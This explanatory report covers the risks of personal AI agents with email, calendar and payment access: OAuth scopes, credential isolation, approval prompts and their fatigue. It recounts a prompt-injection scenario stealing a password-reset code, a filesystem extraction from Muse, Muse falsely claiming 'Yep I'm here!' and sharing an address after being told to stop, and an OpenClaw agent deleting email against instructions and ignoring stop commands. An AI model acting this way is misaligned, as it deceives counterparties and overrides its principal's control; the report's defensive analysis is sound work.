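# Personal AI agents with access to email, calendars and payments: the risks of delegation and the question of disclosure

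## What a personal agent is and whom it deals with

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts. It reads their mail, moves entries in their calendar, writes to people, fills in forms on websites and pays for things. The person it acts for is called the principal, a term from agency law for someone who lets another act in their name. Most of the errands are routine. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) mentions dinner reservations, trip planning and overfull inboxes.

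Most people first encountered AI as a chatbot, which answers questions and leaves any action to the user. A personal agent can act on the user's behalf. Roy Ka-Wei Lee points out in *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that a person can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions may spend money or cancel a booking before anyone notices.

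### The loop

Chatbots and personal agents run on the same kind of language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so an ordinary program wrapped around it does this. This program gives the model the principal's request, any notes it keeps about the principal, and a list of tools, each with a short description, for tasks such as searching the calendar, sending an email or opening a web page. The model then produces either a reply to the principal or a request to use one of the tools, with the details filled in. The program carries out any tool request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply, the program pauses for the principal's input, or the task reaches a limit on time or cost.

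Each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last, so nobody writes out the steps beforehand. The agent can therefore handle an unfamiliar website, but the principal cannot know in advance which steps it will take.

The design dates back to at least 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* described a model that chose among tools and worked on its own computer. OpenAI now labels that post outdated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* listed the tools: a remote web browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. The products of 2026 mainly add the ability to keep working over time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the company's agent continues after its user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. The principal doesn't have to start each task, either. ChatGPT can run a task on a schedule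 or when an event occurs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* explains, and one of OpenAI's examples is updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email. OpenAI's newer agents also look through the connected apps in the background for something useful to do.

It is hard to say where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, describes setting up an agent and struggling at first to see what was new, because he already used AI with access to his documents, correspondence and calendar. He concluded that the difference was in who starts. In a chat, the person opens the conversation and decides when to return to it, while an agent takes on a responsibility. That seems right as a description of the products, but it doesn't give a clean boundary. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ordinary ChatGPT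 has been able to update events in a person's iCloud calendar since 27 October 2026, on every plan. For questions of risk, the useful test is whether the system changes anything through the person's accounts, so a chatbot counts as a personal agent while it is moving a calendar entry.

### One errand and four parties

Suppose Nora has a dental check-up at nine on Thursday, and her employer has just scheduled a meeting for the same time. She texts her agent to move the check-up to next week, in the morning if possible, and goes into another meeting.

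The model chooses seven actions to carry out Nora's one-sentence request. The first is a calendar search, which finds the name of the practice. A second search shows that Tuesday and Wednesday mornings are free next week. A third, this time in her mail, finds the practice's confirmation, with its address and a request for a day's notice of any change. The agent then sends the practice a two-sentence email from Nora's address to ask for either morning. The loop stops because there is nothing more to do until somebody answers. After lunch the receptionist offers Wednesday at half past eight by email, which starts the loop again. The agent accepts, moves the calendar entry and texts Nora the new time.

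This errand involves four parties. Nora is the principal. The company that builds and runs her agent is the provider. The dental practice is the counterparty, which means any person or business the agent writes to, calls, bargains with or buys from. The platform is the company that provides the account the agent works through. Here, that is whichever company supplies Nora's mail and calendar, such as Google or Apple.

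Each party sees something very different. Nora sees her own request and, some hours later, a new time. The provider's computers process everything that passed through the loop, including anything else the mail search found. The platform records some searches and two sent messages. The receptionist sees an email from Nora, which may not show that she didn't write it.

Their agreements differ too. Nora has accepted the terms of both the provider and the platform. The practice has a relationship with Nora, its patient, but none with the company whose software is writing to it, and it never chose to deal with an agent. The platform may object to the use of an agent. Resy, a service for booking restaurant tables, will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A principal could therefore lose an account over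 a booking that the restaurant would have been glad to take.

One company can fill two of these roles. Meta is both provider and platform when people talk to its agent inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns, or when the agent turns a recipe they saved on Instagram into a shopping list. When ChatGPT works in an iCloud calendar, OpenAI is the provider and Apple is the platform.

An agent may also read messages from people who belong to none of the four groups. Nora's mailbox holds emails from her sister and her employer, and some of them may come up when the agent searches for the dentist. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks, about OpenAI's 2025 agent, what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent goes through that user's mail and calendar. The agent never writes to these people, so they are not counterparties and have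 no occasion to find out that it has read their messages.

### The products of late 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) are both dated that day, though some accounts put the release at 22 September. Muse opened to adults in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres that also stores the user's credentials (the passwords and tokens that open their accounts). Muse has its own browser, and Meta advertises that it can fill out forms and negotiate.

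Muse also has the best user figures. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal company data reviewed some weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people give Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million use it in some way. The extra million presumably includes people for whom Muse was working without a new prompt, which would illustrate how these products differ from chatbots. Both figures are large for a product a few weeks old, but small compared with the "billions of people" for whom Meta says it built Muse.

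OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. At first they were available only on its more expensive plans, and individual subscribers in most of Europe could not get them. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company extended dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. The same expansion covered the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, though only users in the United States can buy things through ChatGPT's wallet, according to *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026). A dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). It does not start out connected to them. In the first days after launch, Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found that his dot asked for each further tool when a task required it,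 and he thought the pace well judged.

Instinct comes from a San Francisco start-up, Spear Street Technology, led by Noah Shinn, a former scientist at the AI company Sierra. It has no app. People text or call it, and it takes in their email, messages, calendar, audio, location and screen contents, as SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports. Sources differ on when it launched. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, wrote on 20 August that it had become the most talked-about personal AI launch of the summer in about a week. Dominguez (2026), in *Instinct Is the First AI Assistant You Employ Instead of Operate*, places the launch one week before investors valued the company at $2.5 billion in late August, but Heath (2026) described it as not officially out of stealth. Mid-August is a fair estimate. Instinct was then open by invitation only,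 so it must have had far fewer users than its publicity would suggest.

OpenClaw is older than the other three and, unlike them, is open-source software that people install and run themselves. Muse is modelled on it, according to NDTV's *Meta rolls out Muse but not everyone is sure about privacy* (2026), and Heath found early users describing Instinct as "OpenClaw for normal people". Sacra's *Agents Without Broad Personal Data* explains that OpenClaw appeals to users because an agent can act for them without one company getting a full picture of their lives. The drawback is that users are more or less without a provider. A company may still supply the language model, but the principal has to set the limits, guard the passwords and install the software fixes.

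Other companies have followed. Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

### Three degrees of delegation

How much Nora has delegated depends more on which of three things happens just before an action takes effect than on which of these products she uses.

- **The agent drafts and the person sends.** The message to the practice sits in Nora's drafts folder until she reads it, changes it if she likes, and sends it herself. Schock lists work of this sort among OpenAI's suggested uses for dots, such as spotting a clash of appointments and drafting a message about it.
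- **The agent acts after approval.** Nora gets an approval request, a prompt asking her to allow one particular action, and the agent sends the message once she agrees. Reynar repeats a case from OpenAI's launch post in which a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it when he approved.
- **The agent acts alone.** Nora has given a standing permission, an approval that covers all later actions of the same kind. She hears about the new appointment when it is already in her calendar.

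The middle degree of delegation is unusual. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who looked into hiring a human assistant and found that few existing arrangements allow for anything in between: either the assistant acts fully on your behalf and could defraud you, or the assistant can do nothing useful. She wondered whether AI agents would change that. They have in one respect, because software can hold every message until its principal taps a button, which no employer would have the patience to require of a person.

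According to Axios, a separate system in Muse called Sentinel reviews each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. In its announcement, Meta promises a check with the user before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase, but Axios adds that lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before. OpenAI has users define what a dot may do on its own, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check, alongside the user's custom rules, before the dot acts. OpenAI's business agents need human approval by default for any action that changes or sends something, but the person who configures the agent can alter that, according to the company's *Workspace agents security overview*. By these accounts, which come from the companies themselves, a change of settings can move the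 same agent from asking for approval to acting alone.

A single errand usually mixes degrees of delegation. Nora's agent searched her calendar and mail without asking, and would have done so even if she had insisted on sending every message herself. Sending the messages herself would therefore limit what the agent can do to other people in her name, but would do very little to limit what it reads. If Nora approved the first email, it is also unclear whether she approved accepting Wednesday at half past eight, a time she had never seen. This hardly matters for a check-up, but it would matter if the appointment offered had been for a root canal with a cancellation fee.

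The receptionist cannot tell how much Nora delegated, because an email she wrote, one she approved at a glance and one she never saw all arrive from the same address. The errand therefore raises two questions. The first is what can go wrong for Nora, who has given an agent access to her accounts and lets it act while she is in a meeting. The second is what she and the provider owe the receptionist, who thought the email was from her.

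## What an agent can reach once it is connected

Before Nora's agent could look for the dentist in her calendar, she had to connect it to her accounts. The agent keeps that access between errands, so the access she granted limits how much harm a mistake or a hijacking can do. To connect an account, she can either have the company that runs it issue a token that allows certain actions, or let the agent work in a browser where she is already signed in.

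### Tokens with a limited scope

Suppose Nora's mail and calendar are with Google. Like most large platforms, Google issues tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one company's software limited access to an account held at another. It works like this:

1. Nora taps a button in her agent's app to connect Google. The app opens a page on Google's own site and tells Google which provider is asking and which scopes it wants. A scope is a set of actions that a credential allows, such as reading mail but not sending it.
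2. Nora signs in on Google's page, so the provider never receives her password. Google lists the scopes in ordinary language and asks whether she agrees.
3. If she does, Google sends back a one-time code, which the provider's software exchanges for two tokens. The access token works for about an hour. The refresh token fetches new access tokens, often for months, without any further question to Nora.
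4. Whenever the agent searches her mail, the software attaches the access token to the request. Google checks the token's scopes and refuses anything outside them.

The last step matters most for safety because Google's own servers enforce the limit. If the token only allows reading mail, the agent can't use it to send any, no matter how badly the model misinterprets Nora.

Google publishes its scopes for developers. These are the ones that matter most for a personal agent:

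| Google scope | What it allows | An errand it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| `calendar.freebusy` | Seeing when Nora is busy, without the names of events | Offering a friend some free evenings |
| `calendar.events.readonly` | Reading events on all her calendars | Telling her what is on tomorrow |
| `calendar.events` | Reading, adding, changing and deleting events on all her calendars | Moving the check-up |
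| `gmail.metadata` | Seeing senders, subject lines and dates, but no message text | Counting unanswered emails from her employer |
| `gmail.readonly` | Reading every message | Finding the practice's confirmation |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail, without reading any | Telling guests that a party starts an hour later |
| `gmail.compose` | Writing drafts and sending them | Preparing a reply for Nora to check |
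| `gmail.modify` | Reading, writing, sending, labelling and binning mail | Clearing an overfull inbox |

The dental errand therefore needs three scopes: `calendar.events`, `gmail.readonly` to find the confirmation and the receptionist's reply, and `gmail.send` to write to the practice. Each allows far more than the errand requires. The agent needed one old email and one new one, but `gmail.readonly` lets it read every message in Nora's mailbox. Google has no scope limited to one sender, one conversation or the past month. The metadata scope would hide the text of her messages, but with only that scope, the agent couldn't search the mailbox by keyword and would have trouble finding the confirmation.

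Nora may want her agent to draft messages but leave the sending to her. Google's `gmail.compose` permission allows both, and Google offers no draft-only alternative. If her agent only drafts, that is because its provider's software prevents it from sending.

Calendar scopes have the same fault. No scope lets an agent move an event without also letting it delete one. A variant of `calendar.events` does limit the agent to calendars Nora owns, which would exclude one that her partner shares with her. An agent that can edit events can also contact people, because adding a guest can send that guest an invitation.

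Providers add finer limits. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, and Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. In OpenAI's agents for businesses, an administrator can restrict the details that an action accepts and could, for example, allow email only to certain addresses. These limits fit a single errand much more closely, but the provider enforces them, so if its check fails, Google will still accept the token for everything in the scope.

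### A browser where the principal is already signed in

Many websites don't offer a token that would cover the errand. If Nora's dental practice takes changes only through its patient website, her agent has to click through the site's pages as she would.

When Nora signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any browser that presents the cookie as Nora's. Unlike an OAuth token, an ordinary login cookie doesn't list what an agent is allowed to do, because the site was designed for a person to use. An agent that controls the browser can therefore do everything she can do there. On the dental practice's website, that might include reading her dental records and changing her insurance details, even if she only wanted to move her appointment to a different morning.

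Products differ in how the agent's browser gets signed in to sites. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate browser on a remote computer, which starts without the principal's cookies or saved passwords. The principal signs in to each site when a task requires it. The built-in browser of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a button that imports cookies, and with them saved logins, from the browser the principal already uses. ChatGPT's desktop app can work in the principal's own browser. OpenAI says the app may suggest Chrome when an extension can use an existing signed-in session, and *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of filling out a form on a site where the principal is already signed in.

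The separate browser is the safest of these, at least at first, because Nora has to let the agent into each site deliberately. But in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and the cloud browser stayed signed in, so the agent could also use them when the reviewer worked from a Mac. After a few months of errands, such a browser could hold nearly as many open accounts as Nora's own.

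Some limits remain once an agent is connected. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website in the cloud browser, but approving a site does not limit what the agent may do there. Many sites also require the password or a new code before changing a password or adding a bank payee, even when the user is already signed in.

OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app over the browser when the app supports the task. This is good advice for limiting access, but ChatGPT chooses between the two itself, and a browser login can bypass the limits a user set on the app. If Nora gives her agent a token that only lets it read her calendar and later signs in to Google in the agent's browser, the agent can open Gmail there and send, delete or forward her mail, none of which the token allows.

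### Why email opens other accounts

Nora should be most careful about giving the agent access to her mailbox, even read-only access. Most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email. An agent that can read her mail and use a web browser can request a reset at a shop where she has an account, follow the emailed link and set a new password. It can then use an account Nora never connected, without needing permission to send mail. Some sites email a login code each time instead of using a password, so the agent doesn't even have to reset one.

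The mailbox also shows which accounts there are to open, since years of receipts and welcome messages amount to a list of them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an agent the company has since withdrawn, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While doing this, the agent finds a malicious comment on a web page, which instructs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. The attacker does not need to break into the mailbox because the user has already given the agent access to it.

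How much an agent can reach this way depends on the other account. Someone who can only read Nora's email can't get into a bank account that also requires a code from an app on her phone. A code sent by text message is weaker protection against an agent such as Instinct, which takes in messages as well as email. Nora's Google account is safer than the accounts that rely on it for recovery, because its own recovery messages normally go to another address or to her phone.

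No Gmail scope excludes password-reset emails and login codes. Even `gmail.metadata`, which hides the text of messages, shows subject lines, and some services put login codes in them. A provider could filter out such messages before the model sees them, but Nora would have to trust that the filter works. It would be more reliable to move account recovery to an address that no agent can read, and to protect important accounts with a passkey or an authenticator app.

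### Where the credentials are kept

Meta designed Muse to keep the agent from leaking Nora's passwords, which she might reasonably worry about. The company divides each user's virtual machine into two isolated parts. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), the agent's software, its tools and the user's working files run inside a container, a walled-off environment with its own file system. Full administrator rights inside the container don't carry over to the rest of the machine. The services that matter for security run outside the container. They include the credential service and Sentinel, which reviews Muse's actions, according to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026). The browser and the language model run outside the user's virtual machine.

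Muse can therefore use a credential without exposing it to the model. Mathrubhumi describes surrogate tokens that stand in for the real ones. In such a design, the agent's request to read Nora's mail carries a surrogate, a service outside the container replaces it with the real token, and Google's response goes back to the agent. Meta promises that passwords people type into Muse's browser themselves are also kept from the model.

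This protects Nora against theft of the password, which matters because a stolen password works from any computer and on any other site where she has reused it. A model that has never received the password can't paste it into an email, save it in its notes or be tricked into giving it to an attacker.

The design protects much less against misuse of the access. Muse could forward Nora's mail to a stranger without her password, through the mailbox connection she gave it for its work. Preventing that depends on narrow scopes and on Sentinel stopping the message.

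*I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) shows how much an agent can reach inside its container. James asked Muse to archive the files it could access and send them to his Google Drive, and it did. The archive, 6.8 gigabytes unpacked, held Muse's memory files, agent logs and internal documentation, as well as some SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. James didn't establish whether the keys worked or what they could open. He also didn't break out of the container, and the files came from his own session. The worry is that somebody else who managed to direct his agent could use the same route, an ordinary conversation and a connected account.

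Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that the software separating users' virtual machines from one another and from Meta's own systems also had serious flaws, which Meta's engineers found in the weeks before release.

OpenAI's cloud browser hides the password differently. When a site asks for a login, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing before ChatGPT pauses and shows the user a form. What the user types goes straight to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see it, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't store it. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the signed-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI. When the session expires, the user will have to sign in again, whereas Muse stores the credentials themselves and could presumably sign in alone.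 In either case, the agent has full access to the account for as long as the login lasts.

With a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, this separation is up to the person who installs it. NVIDIA publishes security guidance for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox that blocks all outgoing connections except those the user lists. NVIDIA warns that the agent could leak files, credentials or its conversation history to any permitted address. This warning is more serious than any about Muse's containers, because here the agent may be able to reach the credentials themselves. If the agent handles email, the user must also put the mail service on the list, and the agent could then email that data to anyone.

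### Withdrawing access

Nora can disconnect her agent in its own settings or on a page in her Google account. Google then stops accepting the token, and the agent cannot read anything new. Changing her Google password cancels tokens that include Gmail scopes but leaves a calendar-only token working. Cancelling a token also does not end a session in the agent's browser. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, she would have to clear the site's cookies separately.

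None of this removes what the agent has already read. Parts of Nora's mail may survive in the record of her conversations with the agent, in summaries it wrote and in its memory. James found that Muse keeps its memory in plain text files, with a short sheet of facts, preferences and commitments, and a set of dated notes. If one of those notes records what Nora's dentist wrote, it will still be there after she disconnects Gmail. Privacy International raised the same point about OpenAI's 2025 agent, whose memory feature could store data from connected accounts.

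So Nora has to delete her data as well as disconnect. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, and they can inspect and edit the files on their virtual machine. But Meta keeps backups of that data, as XenoSpectrum notes, so an edit may not remove every copy at once. OpenAI kept chats, browsing history and screenshots from its withdrawn agent until the user deleted them, and then allowed itself up to 90 days to erase them from its systems. Deletion is also much less useful once a model has been trained on the data. Meta and OpenAI both let people opt out of having their data used for training, but opting out doesn't remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

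### What the provider can see

Any mail the agent reads passes through the computers of the company that runs the model. This is true even of a self-hosted agent, unless the principal also runs the model on their own computer. It does not necessarily mean that the company's employees can read the mail.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired that company policy forbids looking inside a user's virtual machine, though Meta technically could. Sheasha adds that limited data still leaves the machine for the model to process and for telemetry (reports on how the software is running). By default, Meta may use what people ask its models, but it promises not to share their conversations or the data on their virtual machines with its advertising systems.

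OpenAI was more specific about its withdrawn agent. It said a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors could see a user's content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models.

Meta has promised a stronger protection, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the entire virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not access it. When Muse launched in September, Meta said this would arrive "later this year". As of 5 December 2026 there was no public report of its release, so Muse's users still have to rely on the policy. If it ships, its protection will also depend on where the language model runs. Muse currently sends text out of the virtual machine for the model to process, and Meta could still read that text unless the model also runs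 somewhere Meta can't access.

### The least access for three errands

Security specialists mostly advise granting agents as little access as possible. In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), Joe Sullivan, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, tells early users to "start narrow" and to widen access as they come to trust an agent. He booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account. He also advises people trying several agents not to give any of them permanent access to their email.

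Following the advice would have made more work for Nora. Without access to her mail, the agent would have had to ask her for the practice's address, and she would have had to pass on the reply. She could avoid some of that if the agent had its own mailbox, where the practice could reply. Narrow grants also tend to widen, because a new errand gives Nora a reason to add access and nothing prompts her to remove it later.

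The table below covers the check-up and two other errands. The last column assumes an ordinary set-up, in which Nora has let the agent read and send mail and edit her calendar, and has left her browser logins in place.

| Errand | What the errand needs | Narrowest grant available | Access in an ordinary set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the dental check-up by email | Next week's free times, one calendar entry, one email conversation, and permission to write to one address | `calendar.events` for the calendars she owns, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | All calendars and the whole mailbox, with power to delete events and write to anyone, for months |
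| Draft replies to this morning's email | Today's messages, and permission to save drafts | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending | The whole mailbox, including reset links and login codes, with power to send |
| Compare electricity plans on the supplier's website | Her current plan and a year of usage | No login, if she downloads the bills herself; otherwise a browser session that she clears afterwards | A session that stays open, with power to switch plans, change payment details or close the account |

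## When the agent acts without asking

Narrow access limits what Nora's agent can do, but before each action that access allows, something still has to determine whether the agent goes ahead, asks her first or does nothing.

The simplest way to make an agent ask before acting is to tell the model to do so. Nora writes "check with me before you send anything", the program around the model includes that sentence in the model's input, and the model usually complies. But if the model produces a request to send an email without checking with her, the program will send it. A stronger method adds a second program that checks every action against its own rules before the action takes effect.

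### How Sentinel handles an action

Sentinel, the system that reviews Muse's actions, uses the stronger method. Suppose Nora's agent were Muse and it was about to email the dental practice:

1. The model produces a request to send the email. The request goes to Sentinel, which runs outside the container where the agent works. The agent can't override it, according to Sheasha.
2. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, a step that SiliconANGLE describes. The policy may be a permission Nora gave earlier or a rule built into the system.
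3. If a policy covers the email, it goes out and Nora sees nothing. If a rule forbids it, Sentinel blocks it.
4. If no policy settles the matter, Nora gets an approval request. David Singleton, the Meta vice president, has said that this request goes to the user directly and not through the model, so a model that an outsider has hijacked can't reword it.

Sheasha concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and the second step is one place where they can get through. A policy records which kinds of action somebody has allowed. If Nora has allowed Muse to write to the practice, the policy permits an email that accepts the wrong Wednesday as well as one that accepts the right one. Meta also runs separate models to check the main model's inputs and outputs, but they check for attacks and grave dangers, not scheduling mistakes.

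A lot therefore depends on what Nora has allowed in advance. She can read a single email and check the address before she approves it, but a standing permission covers emails that nobody has written yet, and the software determines which later actions count as the same kind.

ChatGPT puts both choices on one card. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the card may let the user allow only the current action, allow it and future low-risk actions in the same account, or always allow what the app can do. Under the middle option, ChatGPT may still ask about riskier actions or refuse them. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need an additional safety review. An action may need one if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email and editing a record. Every step of the dental errand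 after the searches fits that description. OpenAI presumably doesn't apply it strictly, because Nora would then still get most of the approval requests she gave the standing permission to avoid.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He did this more out of curiosity than because he was busy. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as going into it "like a guinea pig". One of the listings was a used Logitech keyboard for CA$15.

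The fullest account of how Robb set up Muse comes from Chatbots Behaving Badly, a commentary site. He entered pickup times, payment options and his address as the pickup location, and told Muse to keep its conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". When Muse then asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" rather than "Allow One Time". He thought this let Muse reply to buyers unsupervised, but assumed it would still check with him before agreeing to a price.

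A buyer named Usman offered $10. Muse accepted and sent him the address of Robb's building. Usman had no reason to think he was dealing with software. He drove half an hour with his wife and daughter, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. They arrived at about 9:15 p.m., and he wrote to say so and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 Robb's account replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and did not know he had a buyer. Usman kept writing, gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating.

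Muse then apologised to Usman from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. According to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), Robb heard about all this from Muse late that night and told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. He also told it to stop sharing his address and had friends test whether it obeyed. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Muse shared the address again.

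Singleton replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was at the building.

Robb published screenshots in which Muse gives the times, the false reply and the bad rating, and Singleton did not contest them when he replied. Robb has acknowledged that he supplied the address and that the permission settings were partly to blame, though he found the prompt easy to overlook. The dispute is over what "Allow Always" covered. Sood (2026) points out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots can't show that Muse overstepped a permission, and that Singleton's remark about earlier cases can't rule it out.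 Meta later discussed the episode with Robb, who also reconciled with the buyer, but the company does not appear to have published its findings.

The repeat test is the least supported part, since it rests on Robb's account. If it happened as he describes, it would also be the most damaging part, because an instruction to stop sharing an address isn't open to interpretation the way "Allow Always" is.

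According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, when Robb asked Muse for an explanation, it wrote that it had assumed it could tell buyers the address because he had entered a pickup location and approved automatic replies. It added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." This apparent confession is weak evidence of why Muse acted as it did. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in front of it, and that account may have little to do with what caused the action.

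Robb and Meta could both be right. Muse did request permission, once, at the start. Robb saw answering messages, accepting an offer and giving out an address as three different things, but the software may have treated them all as the same action, sending a Marketplace message. If the permission covered that action, then everything Muse sent that evening fitted the policy and Sentinel had no reason to request approval. This is a guess about how Meta had set up the permission, but it explains the facts without assuming a malfunction.

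It does not explain "Yep I'm here!" No setting in Muse allowed it to lie about where Robb was, and none would have stopped it. The instruction to sound casual and human may have contributed. The address and pickup times may have too, since a model given them could easily have written what a seller would normally say to a buyer at the door.

Muse drew another complaint in the same month as Robb's. The Freedom of the Press Foundation mentions a technology columnist whose private messages Muse reportedly read without his explicit permission.

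### The deleted inbox

Seven months earlier, an OpenClaw agent had started deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She reported the incident on X, and Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot.

Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and had added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting anyway. The screenshot shows the agent running one command after another, with comments such as "Nuclear option" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and shut down its processes.

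TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while Axios has described the incident as the deletion of files from Yue's Mac. Yue's posts are about her inbox, and the commands in the screenshot search and clear a Gmail account, so the lost items were almost certainly emails.

She also explained that the cause was a step called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the program around the model compresses the older part of the record, and the model continues from the shortened version. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives the same explanation. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait. The model then had a task involving old email but no sign that anyone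 wanted to approve the deletions.

As a precaution, Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it did as she asked, before she gave it the real one. That is close to the previous section's advice to start narrow and widen access as trust grows. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so even more weeks of testing on it would not have exposed the fault. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent* quotes her as saying she made a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, since a user who has never heard of compaction has no reason to suspect that an agent's instructions can disappear halfway through a job.

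Yue's instruction failed because it existed only in the text the model was reading. Her messages telling it to stop were also just text in that conversation. A separate program that required approval for every deletion would have enforced that rule whatever happened to the conversation. Yue's only control outside the conversation was to shut the software down, which she eventually did.

When she confronted the agent afterwards, it replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset", and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise has no effect unless the program saves the rule outside the conversation and includes it in the model's input each time.

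### Approval by reflex

More approval requests, which both stories seem to call for, might not be enough. If Muse had asked Robb before sending each message, he would have seen his address in one of them, but he might have tapped "allow" anyway.

The best figure on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. It adds that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks.

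An approval rate of 93% doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. The figure doesn't show how many harmful requests people approve, which is what matters. The evidence that people approve by reflex is Anthropic's observation that attention declined and its decision to redesign the product. Programmers are also unusually well placed to judge requests, because they can generally read the command they are approving. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published an approval rate for its personal agent, although Axios reports that Meta's executives had the same worry, which is why Muse doesn't ask about everything.

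Browser engineers faced this problem well before personal agents existed. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, observes that people think about what agreeing to a prompt will let them do. They may not know the risks, and a prompt that interrupts them has room for very little detail. More detailed choices make the prompt harder to understand. Robb's prompt had two options, and he still misjudged what one of them covered. A prompt with separate switches for prices, addresses and pickup times would have been more precise, but fewer people would have read it.

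Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ask for approval less often. It put the agent in a sandbox, where it can change files in its own workspace but has no network access by default. The agent needs few approvals there, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Anthropic later added an "auto mode", which approves safer actions automatically and catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour (roughly, doing more than the user wanted).

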